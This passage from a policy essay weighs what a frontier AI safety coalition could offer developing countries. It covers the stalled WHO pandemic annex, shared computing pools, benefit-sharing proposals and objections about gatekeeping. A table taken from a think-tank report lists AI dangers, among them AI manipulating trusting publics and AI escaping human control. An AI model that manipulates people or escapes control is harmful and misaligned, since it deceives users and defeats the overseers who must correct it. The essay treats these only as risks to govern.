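Governments have not yet agreed on the annex, so it has delivered nothing. They missed their deadline of May 2026 and gave themselves another year. *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that developing countries want companies to sign binding contracts when they get access to a pathogen. In November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) still gave May 2027 as the target. The agreement can't open for signature until then, which protects developing countries from handing over samples in exchange for a promise but leaves everyone without the protection the agreement was meant to provide.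 The United States, home to many of the largest drug companies, will not be bound by it in any case, as the BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty* points out.

In all three bargains, developing countries got less technology, or weaker promises of it, than they wanted, although the Multilateral Fund did pay out. Governments can pay into a fund themselves, but much of the technology belongs to companies. This is a bad sign for AI, where companies own nearly everything that developing countries want.

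### Reasons of their own

A coalition would need to offer less to governments that already feared frontier AI for their own reasons. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024), published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes six dangers that could give them such reasons. It defines highly capable AI as systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people. The last column of the table adds an assessment of whether limits on frontier AI would help.

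| Danger | Why developing countries are exposed | Would limits on frontier AI help? |
|---|---|---|
| Economic decline | Cheap labour is their main advantage, and foreign companies could automate work they now send abroad | Slower development would buy time, but safety tests wouldn't help |
| Worse armed conflict | Wars are more common, and foreign powers supply the weapons | Partly, by keeping weapons expertise from armed groups |
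| Lasting dictatorship | Courts, regulators and civil society are often weak | Little, because the government that signs may be the one abusing AI |
| Manipulation | People trust technology more and have had less schooling | Yes, if testers look for it |
| Cultural subordination | Developers train models mostly on Western data and judgements | Little, though testing in local languages would |
| Mass death from AI that escapes control | Everyone is exposed | Yes |

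Abungu and colleagues argue that public optimism about AI makes people easier to manipulate, because those who trust an AI system as they would a friend will follow its suggestions more readily. They cite surveys in which people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in rich countries did, and note that in Brazil, trust in AI was much higher than understanding of it. The argument is plausible, but the surveys don't show that trusting publics are easier to fool, and online samples exaggerate how trusting these publics are.

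Abungu and colleagues also argue that national laws won't be enough. People can get round a ban on a foreign model with a virtual private network, and the data centres that run it may be in another country. They knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI. That overlooks Brazil, whose data protection authority ordered Meta in July 2024 to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts and lifted the ban weeks later, after Meta agreed to changes. The case suggests that a large market can influence a foreign company. Most developing countries have much smaller markets, which is a good reason for them to act together.

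A frontier safety coalition would do little about most of the dangers that particularly threaten developing countries, such as lost jobs and dictatorship. It would most directly address loss of control over AI, but developing countries are not especially exposed to that danger. To give these governments more reason to join, a coalition could take on some of their concerns, for example by testing for manipulation in Hausa or Bengali.

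Abungu and colleagues recommend that governments appoint expert groups to study highly capable AI in particular, and form coalitions to press leading companies and Western governments. An expert group costs little and would let a government reach its own view of the danger, which it may trust more than a warning from a country that wants it to sign an agreement.

### What could the coalition offer?

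Dennis and colleagues divide the possible benefits into three kinds: resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the money. Money is the most flexible, since a government could spend it on AI or on clean water, but it is also hard to get. Only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023, and under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, companies would share their profits only once those profits were enormous.

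Access to finished systems is easier to provide but may already be widespread. Dennis and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that moderate use of an advanced model cost about $18 a month, equal to 9% of monthly income per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia. They also noted that prices were falling fast and that most of the world could download models close to the frontier for free. A coalition can't demand much in return for something countries can get without joining. If American companies offered discounts to countries that accepted safety rules, a government could turn down the rules and choose a free Chinese model instead. This is another reason the bargain would be much stronger with China in it.

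Shared computing pools are more promising, because chips can't be downloaded the way software can. Participants in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* looked for lessons in Gavi, an alliance that pools money to buy vaccines for poorer countries. The regional pools proposed at the Bridgetown summit would share computing power in a similar way. The coalition could reserve them for members, which would give small states a reason to join.

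Other proposals make access conditional on safety commitments. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, written from an American policy perspective, suggests that the United States could offer money or monitored use of its companies' private models to help secure international agreements. Dennis and colleagues mention a version based on "Atoms for Peace", the 1950s American programme that spread civilian nuclear technology. Members would commit to safe development and agree not to pass dangerous models to non-members.

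Researchers at Oxford take a broader view. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, build the safety condition into the definition of benefit-sharing, and treat preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities as one of its three pillars, along with redistributing economic gains and transferring technology and skills. A related workshop proposed four measures for the New Delhi summit, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) describes:

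- Public AI infrastructure, modelled on India's digital payment system, with shared datasets and models, and computing credits from Indian supercomputers
- A review, led by developing countries, of the good and harm that AI does there after companies release it
- Cheaper licences and shared patents, as in agreements that widened access to medicines
- Coalitions of countries with a common need, such as computing power or a reliable electricity grid, whether they are rich or poor

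The workshop wanted the summit's signatories to commit to openly available models and representative datasets, but the New Delhi Declaration contains no such commitment. These measures would mostly help countries use AI safely and would require little of them in return, so they are a good way to build trust but a weak basis for a bargain over frontier AI. The review could still affect such a bargain, because a government that had recorded harm in its own hospitals would have better evidence of what it would gain from stricter testing.

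### Three objections

**Wider access could spread dangerous capabilities.** A coalition that gave its members access to powerful AI might create the danger it was meant to prevent. Dennis and colleagues point out that wider access would let more people misuse the technology. More developers at the frontier could also increase the pressure to skip safety tests. India used a reactor supplied by Canada for its 1974 nuclear test, which shows that the worry is realistic.

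The danger of sharing AI depends on what the coalition shares. Money, electricity and a tool that detects crop disease add very little risk. Companies can also let people use a model over the internet without giving them a copy, so they can refuse dangerous requests and cut off abusers. If the coalition shares computing power, cloud providers could check whether a user appears to be training a high-risk model. Openly releasing the most capable models is much harder to defend because developers can't recall them, although it would give developing countries the most independence.

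**Rich countries may not keep their promises.** In the invented example, a government that sees only a 50% chance of being paid would want an offer twice as large. Dennis and colleagues add that a country that had come to depend on the benefits could be left worse off than before by a broken promise.

*Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) asks the G7 for "enforceable guarantees" of safe and lasting access to computing power, data and models. Such guarantees would be difficult to enforce against a G7 government, so a deal carried out in small steps would be safer. A coalition could install the chips before a member's obligations began, much as developing countries want companies to sign contracts before receiving virus samples. The Montreal Protocol offers another model, since its members acknowledged that developing countries' ability to comply would depend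 on receiving money and technology.

**Conditions can look like gatekeeping.** Pakistan has already objected to slowing frontier AI on these grounds. Dennis and colleagues describe how a powerful state could impose new export controls and then offer to relax them in exchange for political concessions, giving developing countries only what they could have bought before. Even sincere safety measures can limit independence. If foreign officials can see everything a Kenyan laboratory runs on a shared computer, the laboratory gives up some control over its research in return for computing power.

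Trade penalties make the problem worse. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites research that found treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement, and the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders probably helped. But a ban on selling AI chips to countries outside the coalition would hurt a poor country that had no objection to safety but hadn't finished ratifying. A long grace period and free legal and technical help would reduce that harm.

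Developing countries would have more reason to trust the conditions if they had a real vote on them, as they do in the Multilateral Fund, and if the same conditions applied to the countries that build frontier AI. Inspectors who checked a shared computing pool in Nairobi would then also have to check the much larger data centres in Texas and Inner Mongolia. The United States and China have not agreed to such inspections, and until they do, a Kenyan or Pakistani minister can reasonably ask why smaller facilities should be inspected first.
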